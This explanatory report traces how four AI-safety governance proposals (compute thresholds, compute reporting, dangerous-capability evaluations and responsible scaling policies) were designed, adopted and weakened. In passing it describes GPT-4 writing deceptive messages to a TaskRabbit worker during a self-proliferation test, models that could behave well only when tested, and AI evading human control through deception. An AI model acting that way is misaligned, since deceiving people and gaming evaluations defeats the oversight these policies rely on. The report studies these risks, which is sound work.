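# Whether AI safety ideas keep working in law and company practice after their authors lose access

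## What it means for an idea to outlast its authors' access

In 2022 and 2023, a small community of AI safety researchers developed four proposals for governing frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Governments and companies took up all four. From 2025, many of the people who had argued for the proposals lost their direct access to the US federal government. The proposals remain in statutes and company documents that other people now write and administer.

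Two of the proposals are based on computing power. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that computers perform to make a model. Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about large training runs or large computing clusters. Much of the early case for both came from researchers at and around the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that began at Oxford University.

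A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind led an early paper on such tests. In May 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that he wanted outsiders to run them as well as a company's own staff, because outsiders make the developer accountable and can check its safety claims. The remaining proposal, the responsible scaling policy, is a developer's commitment to add named safeguards, or stop, when a model reaches a named capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, developed the idea with the AI company Anthropic, which published the first such policy in September 2023. Other companies use other names for theirs, and "safety framework" covers them all.

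### Access and influence

Access means being able to advise, draft for or work inside the body that decides. The AI safety community had a good deal of access in Washington in the autumn of 2023. That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Open Philanthropy's own description of its technology fellowship, fellows in the executive branch write and edit policy documents, brief the officials they work for and help agencies coordinate, which puts them very close to decisions they have no authority to make.

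Access is easier to document than its effects. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, entered the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities and other outside bodies. In his reply to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Buchanan said that he had answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff, and pointed out that President Trump had used the same statute to hire AI experts. Records can show who worked where and who paid them, but seldom what an official would have advised without that arrangement, and staff who helped with a bill or an order can rarely talk about it.

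Influence is the difference a person or an idea makes to what others do. Someone can have access without influence, like a fellow in the right office whose memos nobody reads. Influence can also continue after access ends. Samuel Plimsoll, a British member of Parliament, campaigned in the 1870s for a line painted on the hull of cargo ships to show when they were carrying too much. He left the House of Commons in 1880 and died in 1898. Ships still carry the line, and a captain who has never heard of Plimsoll can have trouble leaving port if the ship sits too low in the water.

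Plimsoll's line lasted because it spread into rules that other people wrote and enforced. In this report, "diffusion" means the same kind of spread for the four AI ideas, into laws, standards and company practice written by others. Diffusion lets people the authors have never met carry an idea on, but the drawback for the authors is that those people can also reword it.

### The case for moving early

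In mid-2023, some members of the AI safety community began to argue that it should use its access quickly. Within about three months, open letters on AI risk had made headlines around the world, the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had put their reputations behind warnings of the danger, and the British government had announced a summit on AI safety. These newcomers to the issue could do things that safety researchers could not. A government, for example, can require companies by law to submit their models to outside audit. But their arrival also meant that the researchers would soon be one voice among many, so the community's influence might be at its peak and might fall quickly.

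The second half of the argument was about path dependence, the tendency of early choices to constrain later ones. An academic laboratory is easier to influence while it is choosing its first research agenda than it is some years later. If governments are like that too, a month spent with officials in 2023 is worth more than one in 2026. Safety researchers should therefore build relationships and write plain summaries of their work, even if their research suffers somewhat. The proposal included doubts that public interest in AI risk would last and that the subject would stay nonpartisan.

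The guess that access would be brief proved correct, at least in Washington. The argument depends more on the claim about starting points, since there is little reason to hurry if later officials start over. That claim is also ambiguous, because it would count as path dependence whether later drafters kept the operative clause or kept only its vocabulary. Early drafting may also preserve early mistakes. For example, a compute threshold that suited the models of 2023 stays in a statute until somebody amends it.

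Later encounters also create path dependence. Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, argues this about the Trahan–Obernolte bill, a later proposal in Congress that many safety advocates declined to support. He thinks the bill was in all likelihood never going to pass, but he worries about what a politician looking for new approaches to frontier AI will learn from how it fails. If he is right, a community that has lost its early access still shapes what comes next by how it responds to other people's drafts.

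Seeking access also invites distrust. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* describes the safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, such as raising a lot of money and gaining influence within governments and companies. The term is not an accusation of selfishness, but good motives and self-interested ones often lead to the same behaviour, so an outsider cannot tell how far to trust the stated ones. Politico was in this position when it wrote of a "sprawling network". Those who argue for early influence have no good answer to this problem, because the quicker and more successful the push for access, the more it looks like what the critics suspect.

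### Whether lost access is a point of no return

For people who expect AI to become catastrophically dangerous, losing access raises the question of whether it is too late. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defined the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day could come years before any AI system held political power. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, fairly weak systems spread through the economy and make so much money that opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to overcome, and the people who were worried wish they had built a political movement earlier. He allowed that their influence might also decline gradually over several years rather than end on a single day.

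A critic replied that the idea has no meaning until one specifies the remedy, and gave the example of a falling ball. A one-kilogram ball dropped from rest has a momentum of 9.8*t* kilogram-metres per second after *t* seconds. A net that can stop a momentum of at most *X* can catch the ball during the first *X*/9.8 seconds, and a net twice as strong allows twice as long. The time at which it becomes too late to stop the ball therefore depends on the net. Kokotajlo accepted that his date is relative to a particular group and to the influence the group has now.

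The reply bears on ideas that have outlived their authors' access. The point of no return may already have passed in 2025 if the only remedy is advice from members of the community to the White House, but it may not have if the remedies include a rule that a regulator elsewhere applies without the community's help.

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many safety researchers read, is about whether the AI safety community has passed the point after which disaster from AI is both likely and effectively outside its control. The series reconstructs the plan of 2024 in three steps: buy time, get useful intellectual work out of AI systems that are powerful but not too powerful, and turn that work into technical and political solutions. Responsible scaling policies were the main way to buy time. Evaluations provided the tests needed to trigger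 conditional commitments, and worrying results might also create political will. The community also invested heavily in Anthropic, partly for a "seat at the table". The writer judges that by early 2026 many of the governance plans had failed and the political situation was bad in the United States and abroad.

*Have we already lost?* nonetheless concludes that we have not. Its grounds for hope are that most of the government safety institutes and company safety teams still exist, the American public is deeply sceptical of AI, and the quarrel between the United States and Europe has made European governments likelier to act on their own. These grounds are not equally strong. An institute's existence is weak evidence that it still does what its founders wanted. The post concedes that public scepticism has more to do with electricity use and lost jobs than with catastrophe, so the laws it produces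 may not be aimed at preventing catastrophe.

One reader of *Have we already lost?* objected that "outside of our control" is a bad definition of losing if other actors might be able to steer. Another thought that the 2024 plan had belonged to one circle within the field, and that other people had been working to keep other plans alive. Britain provides some support for this view. The campaign group ControlAI took a more direct route there, advertising to the public and cold-emailing politicians. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that in little more than a year the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, of whom 112 have backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. The count is the group's own, and lawmakers' support for a campaign is still far from legislation. Still, a community can lose influence in one capital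 while gaining attention in another.

Whether a loss of access is final depends a good deal on the state of the rules the community left behind. If a rule still works, the public stays protected, but the rule's authors can no longer correct or extend it. If only the wording survives, the protection is gone too, and the people most likely to notice no longer have the access they need to point it out. Some rules work today but need regular repair, and for these the loss of access does its damage later.

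### Four checks

Telling these cases apart requires more than finding the idea's name in a document. Four checks, applied to each law or company policy in turn, separate the ways in which a rule can stop working:

1. The text is in force. The law has taken effect, or the policy is the company's current one, and no court, later statute or revision has removed it.
2. The operative part is in the text. This is the clause that makes the idea change what a developer does, such as the duty to stop.
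3. The threshold or test still picks out dangerous models.
4. Someone acts when a model or a developer triggers the rule, whether that is a regulator, a court or the company's own management.

Plimsoll's line once passed the first of these and failed the second. The Merchant Shipping Act of 1876 required British shipowners to paint a load line on their ships but let them decide where. An owner could therefore obey the law and still overload a ship by painting the line higher. Parliament took the choice away in 1890, when Plimsoll had been out of the House for ten years but was still campaigning. A law on frontier models could have the same defect if it required every large developer to publish a safety framework but let the developer decide what the framework commits it to. A company could then comply with a document that promises to "consider appropriate measures" if a model turns out to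 be able to help build a weapon. In this report, "emptying" means the loss of an idea's operative part while its name and form remain.

The checks need different kinds of evidence. Anyone who can read the text can tell whether it is in force and whether it contains a duty. Checking whether a threshold still identifies the dangerous models requires evidence about the models, and the answer can change even if the text doesn't. Enforcement can be tested only when something triggers the rule, so a rule that nobody has yet triggered has neither passed nor failed. A company's good conduct doesn't prove that a rule works, because the company may have held back a model out of its managers' or lawyers' fear and might have done the same without the rule.

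### If the ideas were mistaken

All of this assumes that the four ideas were worth keeping, which some critics dispute. In 2023, Politico described one version of their complaint, that attention to an AI apocalypse could crowd out other worries and benefit the leading AI companies with ties to the network. Fortune (2023), in a newsletter a few days later, named OpenAI and Anthropic among those companies. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic that had reportedly grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A funder's shareholding does not refute an argument for a rule, but it is a fair reason to ask who benefits from the rule.

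Other objections concern the designs themselves. Training compute may be too crude a proxy for danger. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A responsible scaling policy may make a company look careful while it keeps building what its own staff fear. Someone who holds one of these views has no reason to regret that a threshold no longer triggers duties or that a company has softened its policy, and may reasonably consider the change an improvement.

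The four checks cannot settle that disagreement, because they measure whether an idea still does the job its designers gave it, and a rule could pass all four and still be bad policy. The check on thresholds and tests comes closest to judging whether a rule is good policy. If a compute threshold never tracked danger, it fails that check from the day it takes effect, and the critics were right about it. The two camps have less to disagree about when it comes to emptied rules, because developers and officials keep paying for the paperwork whichever side was right about the original idea.

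## To September 2023: the four ideas as first written

We can judge whether a law or a company has dropped the operative part of an idea only if we know what that part was. The founding texts of the four ideas all date from between March and September 2023, and a fairly small group of people wrote them. Seven researchers co-wrote both the main paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, published in May, and the main paper on regulating frontier models, published in July. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano both co-wrote the May paper. Christiano also supplied much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies.

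The ideas fit together, perhaps because of this overlap. Training compute is used to identify the models that deserve attention, a report notifies a government about them, tests show what they can do, and the results determine whether the developer may continue.

### How to estimate training compute

For a large language model, the usual estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is a count of operations. To make a prediction about one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

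Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta published both numbers. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) listed the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 took about 120 times as much.

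A developer can apply the formula before training starts, because it has already chosen the size of the model and the amount of text. The formula leaves out the quality of the text and the training method, which both affect what the finished model can do.

### The compute threshold as a filter

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for special rules for a small class of broadly trained models that are capable enough that they might pose severe risks to public safety. Dangerous abilities can appear in such models without warning, even after release, and developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. Models can also spread beyond their intended users. Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and offered it to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

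Anderljung and colleagues thought that regulation should begin while a developer is still building a model, since thieves can take it before release. A regulator then has to know which projects the rules cover before there is a model to test, and training compute is one of the few relevant facts available that early. In an appendix, they offered 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a threshold above which any broadly capable model would count as potentially dangerous. They liked that such a threshold is simple and objective, and that anyone who can afford that much computing, which would cost close to $100 million or more, can probably afford to comply. Models below the threshold might get a blanket exemption, to spare academics and small companies. Llama 3.1 405B, which used a little over a third of that compute, would have been exempt.

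Anderljung and colleagues stressed that they had no definite recommendation, and they saw the main defect of a fixed threshold. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing produces a more capable model. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 takes 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. That is an eighth of the threshold, so its developer has no duties. The researchers suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as models improved on standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They also saw that one company could publish a model just below the threshold and another could train it further until it passed the threshold, so they proposed some minimal rules on open release for models ten or a hundred times smaller.

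Another definition would exempt every model that seemed weaker than the strongest one already shown to be safe, but a smaller model with a better algorithm might still be more dangerous. Some of the authors would have preferred to cover any project that used more computing than the models already in use, a threshold that would change automatically as new models came into use.

A developer above the threshold would have to assess its model for dangerous abilities and for how reliably people can control it, let outside experts examine it, base its release decision on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. If the developer could not reduce severe risks with enough confidence, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it. Anderljung and colleagues expected self-regulation to fall short. They discussed a supervisory authority that could fine developers,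 and licences for releasing or even developing the riskiest models, though they thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023. Because the threshold only determined which developers had these duties, a legislature could copy the number exactly and attach much weaker duties to it.

An example in *Frontier AI Regulation* supports the objection that compute is a poor proxy for danger. Researchers had set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it generated over 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. The authors wanted more targeted laws for such systems, since a threshold for large general-purpose models would not have covered this one.

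Supporters of thresholds largely accepted the objection and narrowed their claim. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, because it stands in for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. It concludes that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is still the best available first filter, because regulators can measure it, know it early and have outsiders verify it. It says models above the threshold should then face notification duties, tests and risk assessments, and that the results should determine the safeguards.

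This is a good answer as long as the closer look follows. If a law requires little of models above its threshold, it relies on the crude measure alone and the objection applies in full. The answer also depends on which kind of mistake the filter makes. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, but nobody examines a dangerous model below it, and better algorithms increase the number of dangerous models that fall below it.

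### Reporting, and how a government could check it

A threshold is of little use to a regulator who does not know what developers are building. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to get this information through voluntary disclosure, mandatory reports, audits or whistleblower protection, and thought governments could consider starting right away. They also saw a danger in the reports, because details of a frontier model are worth stealing, so a regulator should ask only for what it clearly needs and let few people see it.

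A company or government that breaks a rule on training AI models will probably also lie when reporting its training. Shavit, then at Harvard, asked what would be enough to catch a developer that would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply. He based his approach on nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can make uranium for a power station or a bomb, and the same chips can train a harmless model or a harmful one, so an inspector who only sees the equipment learns very little.

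Large training runs leave a physical trace, because they occupy hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Shavit proposed that at random moments each chip should save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and record a short digital fingerprint of that copy. The developer would keep a full record of the training run, including the data and settings, and would have to show that the recorded run produces the fingerprints on the chips. Governments would also track who owns the chips, so that developers couldn't train on chips that inspectors didn't know about. This is feasible because very few companies can make such chips.

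An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a share *q* of an owner's chips hold a fingerprint from a forbidden run, the chance that none of *s* randomly chosen chips holds one is (1 − *q*)ˢ. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the run, the sample must be large enough to bring this down to 0.1.

An owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 3,800 of them, working at full speed, to finish a secret run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days. If each of those chips saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of them will hold one by the end. That makes *q* about 3.6 per cent, so the inspector has to check a little over 60 chips a month. Shavit's own figure for this case is 771 a year. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, which is about thirty times smaller, the inspector would have to check about 24,300 chips a year, so the method is much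 better suited to the largest runs.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to make roughly 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector can make a thousand checks a year, that requires about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

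Shavit acknowledged that his design had unsolved problems. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the security features it needed. Chips had no simple way to distinguish training an AI model from other work, such as running a climate simulation, so some would have to be exempt. Small training runs would escape monitoring altogether, and once someone had trained a dangerous model, others could copy it without leaving a trace and run it on ordinary hardware. Shavit did not want to extend the monitoring to personal computers because he thought that much surveillance was unacceptable. The design also assumes that the most advanced models will continue to need very large training runs.

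A government can adopt the duty to report without any of this machinery, and the duty is far easier to legislate for. But Anderljung and colleagues thought a regulator might also need powers to demand information, visit sites and order audits. Without such powers, a government has to rely on what the developer tells it.

### Tests that can stop a training run

Developers do not choose most of what a general-purpose model learns, and a company that wants a good coding assistant may get one that can also hack. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed testing models for such abilities. They were concerned with harm such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which very few existing tests addressed. They listed nine kinds of ability, including attacking computer systems, deceiving people, helping to build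 weapons, and self-proliferation, which means spreading to other machines and obtaining the money and computing power to keep running there. They also wanted separate tests of whether a model would use its abilities harmfully without being asked. Their rule of thumb was that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm in the wrong hands.

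METR, under its old name, had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. During the GPT-4 test, the evaluators had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

Unlike ordinary research on a model, a test requires somebody to act on the result. Shevlane and colleagues set out when developers should test. Before a large training run, the developer tests earlier or smaller models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It repeats the tests at intervals during the run. Its own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors examine the finished model before release, and testing continues afterward because users discover abilities that the developer missed.

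If the results are worrying enough, the developer should delay the planned run or pause the current one. It should then find out why the ability appeared, and change the training method or settle for a weaker model. In a footnote, the authors advised companies not to make firm promises to customers and investors about release dates, and to have other projects ready for chips left idle by a delay or pause. They thought that in time an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve risky training runs.

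Tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. The testers may have asked in the wrong way. GPT-3 had been out for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step could significantly improve its answers. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only during the test. Some abilities emerge only in larger models, so tests on small ones can mislead. Tests also leave out dangers that nobody has thought of.

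Shevlane and colleagues made all of these points themselves. They described evaluation as necessary but insufficient, and warned that companies might trust good results too much and release risky models. They also worried that developers would train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen rigged cars to pass emissions tests, and suggested that evaluators keep some tests private.

Anderljung and colleagues' partial remedy was to treat a clean result as provisional. When testers find no severe risk but considerable uncertainty remains, the developer should restrict who can obtain the model and monitor it closely, perhaps for 12 months, before anyone classes it as safe. It should also repeat a lighter version of the assessment about every three months, since new tools and techniques can make an old model more capable. This works only while the model stays on the company's own servers, where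 the company can withdraw it. Because a model that anyone can download can't be withdrawn, they wanted developers to hold back from open release until safety was reasonably clear.

An evaluator can also set the test to raise an alarm at abilities well short of the dangerous ones. Missing one of these abilities matters less, because the model would still have to improve before it became dangerous. Early alarms also mean more false alarms, and in 2023 nobody knew how to build tests that warned reliably without raising them constantly. These precautions reduce the damage from a mistaken all-clear but do not make the all-clear more reliable, and a regulator who sees only "no dangerous capability found" cannot tell how hard the company looked.

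### The if-then structure of a responsible scaling policy

Shevlane and colleagues wrote that worrying results should lead to a pause but left open how worrying they had to be. A responsible scaling policy is meant to settle that in advance. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) shows the steps with the example of a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon:

1. Capability level. The developer names an ability that its present protections cannot handle, such as walking a would-be terrorist through the necessary laboratory work.
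2. Test. It evaluates its models for this ability often enough to catch early signs of it.
3. Required safeguard. It decides beforehand what it would need in order to handle such a model. Users, including its own staff, must be unable to get the model's help with a weapon, and security must be good enough that nobody can steal the model.
4. Pause. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it does not put the model to use, even inside the company. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the model as well as it can and develops no more models with this ability until its security has improved.

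The policy therefore calls for a pause only when the ability is present and the safeguard is missing. METR hoped this would appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. People who expect dangerous abilities soon should expect the policy to stop development soon, while those who consider the fears overblown should expect the condition never to be met, and so lose little by agreeing. Both groups have to trust the tests for this to work.

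METR also asked for accountability. Outsiders should be able to check whether the company was keeping its commitments and to criticise the policy, and the company should not change the policy hastily or secretly.

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation, with first suggesting such policies. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anderljung and colleagues had used a similar test, under which providing a weapon recipe that anyone can already find easily does not make a model dangerous.

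The operative part of Anthropic's policy was a promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to scale outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for the level in question. Anthropic made this promise in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government's call for such policies. It called the promise perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy, but removed it in a later version. One ASL-3 safeguard had the same form. Anthropic promised not to deploy a model at that level if expert testers trying to misuse it found any meaningful risk of catastrophe, and pointed out that this is more than a promise to test. A company that promises only to test can still release the model whatever the testers find.

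In 2023 Anthropic had not yet written the policy's safeguards for ASL-4, but it committed to writing them before it reached ASL-3. It warned that they might depend on unsolved research problems, such as how to show from a model's internal workings that the model was unlikely to do something catastrophic.

METR's design also had an exception, because the world may become less safe if cautious companies stop while reckless ones continue. A developer could include a clause allowing it to continue in some scenarios if it considered the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Few executives would lightly admit, in effect, that their own product poses an immediate risk of catastrophe. A later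 company that kept the exception but dropped the admission would find the exception much easier to use.

### A conditional pause or a licence to continue

The most obvious complaint about scaling policies was that they let companies set their own limits. A company decides which abilities count as dangerous, chooses the tests and safeguards, and then judges whether it has met its own standard. METR replied that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that scaling policies were a first step for companies rather than a substitute for law. It expected more than one developer to have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, companies would learn from running the tests, and regulators could later borrow the methods that worked and hire the people who had used them.

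METR had to make its position on regulation clearer after it published its post on scaling policies. A forum copy from late September, *ARC Evals*, opens by describing the policies as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe and mentions avoiding undue burdens on developers. METR changed the post on 26 October, after readers worried that it seemed to present the policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate worldwide pause if one were achievable. In the revised opening, METR claims a significant reduction in risk compared with "business as usual" and states that it does not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future. METR added that its staff held varying views on regulation and on pauses.

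By then a debate had started on LessWrong about what the policies really were. The forum's index page on them, edited by elifland (2023), lists essays by Christiano and by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with the framing of its post. Some people on the forum wanted AI companies to stop building larger models immediately. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that these pause advocates had no coherent policy to offer, while scaling policies were concrete and already available. Under a good scaling policy, a company may train a larger model only if evaluations show that this is appropriate. Hubinger considered such policies basically necessary as a first step, and thought that public support could decide whether they succeeded.

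Siméon Campos titled his essay *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He later helped develop a standard, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, including Campos, 2025) bases its scores for twelve company documents on it. The standard begins one step earlier than a scaling policy does. A company first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and derives its capability limits and safeguards from that figure. If it skips this step, its choice of safeguards still determines how much risk it accepts, but outsiders have no figure to dispute. The standard keeps the if-then form of a scaling policy, including the pause when a company cannot achieve a required safeguard. Campos and METR therefore disagree less than the essays' titles suggest. They both accept the if-then rule but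 differ over who sets its terms and on what basis.

"Pause if it is dangerous" and "continue unless it is dangerous" differ only when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous. In those cases, some parts of the 2023 texts favour stopping and others favour continuing. METR wanted limits that would also cover models that "strongly might be" unsafe, which favours stopping, as does Anthropic's promise to write the ASL-4 safeguards before reaching ASL-3, if the company keeps it. The exception for rivals favours continuing, as does letting the company itself decide when its safeguards are good enough to end a pause.

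Whether a policy works as a pause or as a licence therefore depended largely on how companies would revise the wording once they were free to. The later record favours the sceptics. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for significant actions such as pausing, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found that 75 per cent of the changes he traced between versions weakened or removed a commitment. Neither finding refutes Hubinger, who was defending good policies, but they show how much his argument depended on the policies being good.

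### The operative parts

The founding texts give the four ideas these operative parts:

| Idea | Founding text | Operative part | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Anderljung and colleagues | A developer above the line must assess its model, let outsiders examine it, and hold it back if severe risks remain | A number in a statute with weak duties or none |
| Compute reporting | Anderljung and colleagues; Shavit | A developer must tell the government about large training runs, and the government can check the report | A form that nobody can verify |
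| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Shevlane and colleagues | Bad results delay or pause training, or block release | A published test result that binds nobody |
| Responsible scaling policy | METR; Anthropic | The developer pauses if a model reaches a named capability and the named safeguard is missing | A document in which the company promises to consider its options |

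## October 2023 to mid-2025: governments adopt the ideas, then their advocates lose access

On 30 October 2023, six weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on AI. It gave compute thresholds and compute reporting the force of law in the United States. Within a year, governments and companies had also adopted the other two ideas, though usually without giving anyone the power to stop a developer.

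### The American order

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to do so. The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. GovInfo, the US government's document archive, has the order's full text.

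Companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own figures, the duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
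- any computing cluster in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

A cluster running at that maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second would complete 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a training run of that size would take some weeks. At the chip speed in Shavit's example, a cluster this powerful needs about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power, so the government would know about the machines even if a developer didn't report a training run.

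The threshold for biological data is a thousand times lower than the general one, which partly addresses the objection that a threshold for large models misses narrow but dangerous ones. The rule probably still would not have covered the drug-discovery system that generated thousands of candidate poisons, because that system worked with small chemical molecules, not biological sequences.

Parts of the order closely resemble the founding papers. Anderljung and colleagues had offered 10²⁶ as an example threshold three months earlier. The order called for tests of "self-replication or propagation", which is roughly what METR had tested GPT-4 for, and directed Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. The drafters evidently knew the safety community's ideas, but other things also influenced the White House. Biden's then deputy chief of staff said the president grew more worried after watching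 a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue machine (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

Section 4.2 did not require developers to hold back dangerous models. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) described a duty to share test results before release, but section 4.2 set no such deadline and required information "on an ongoing basis". A company could have reported that its model could help build a weapon and released it the next day without breaching this part of the order. The order therefore included the operative part of compute reporting but not the operative part of the compute threshold.

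### What Commerce did with the reports

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. On paper, Commerce therefore had the powers that Anderljung and colleagues thought a regulator might need to check a developer's claims.

Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline for doing so. In September it proposed making the reports permanent and quarterly. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that major developers and cloud providers had answered the survey by then.

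Under the proposed rule, a company above a threshold would report what it had done in the past quarter and planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed. The threshold for models stayed at 10²⁶. The proposal set the networking speed for clusters at 300 gigabits per second, three times the order's figure, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

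Using a defence statute changed the official purpose of the reports. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), the proposed rule, justifies them by the needs of the defence industry. It says the government needed to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment, how enemies might misuse them, and whether the government should act to "stimulate development" of them. Safety researchers had wanted the reports to give governments early warning of danger, but officials could have used the same information to speed up the industry.

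### The summits and the institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute that week. The British institute would test frontier models. The American one, inside the Commerce Department, would also write guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) describes these guidelines as voluntary.

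Shevlane had wanted outsiders to test models, and institutes in two governments were now hiring people to do it. But the institutes had access to models by agreement with the companies, and neither could delay a release. Governments thus adopted dangerous-capability evaluation without the rule that gives it effect, that a bad result should stop a release.

Responsible scaling policies did better at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed commitments that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, naming the thresholds at which a severe risk became "intolerable" and explaining how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold,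 the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The promise was voluntary. Each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. One clause also allowed the companies' approaches, including the promise to stop, to "evolve" as the science developed, as long as they explained the changes in public. METR had also expected policies to change, so the clause was reasonable in itself, but it let a company weaken its framework without breaking its promise.

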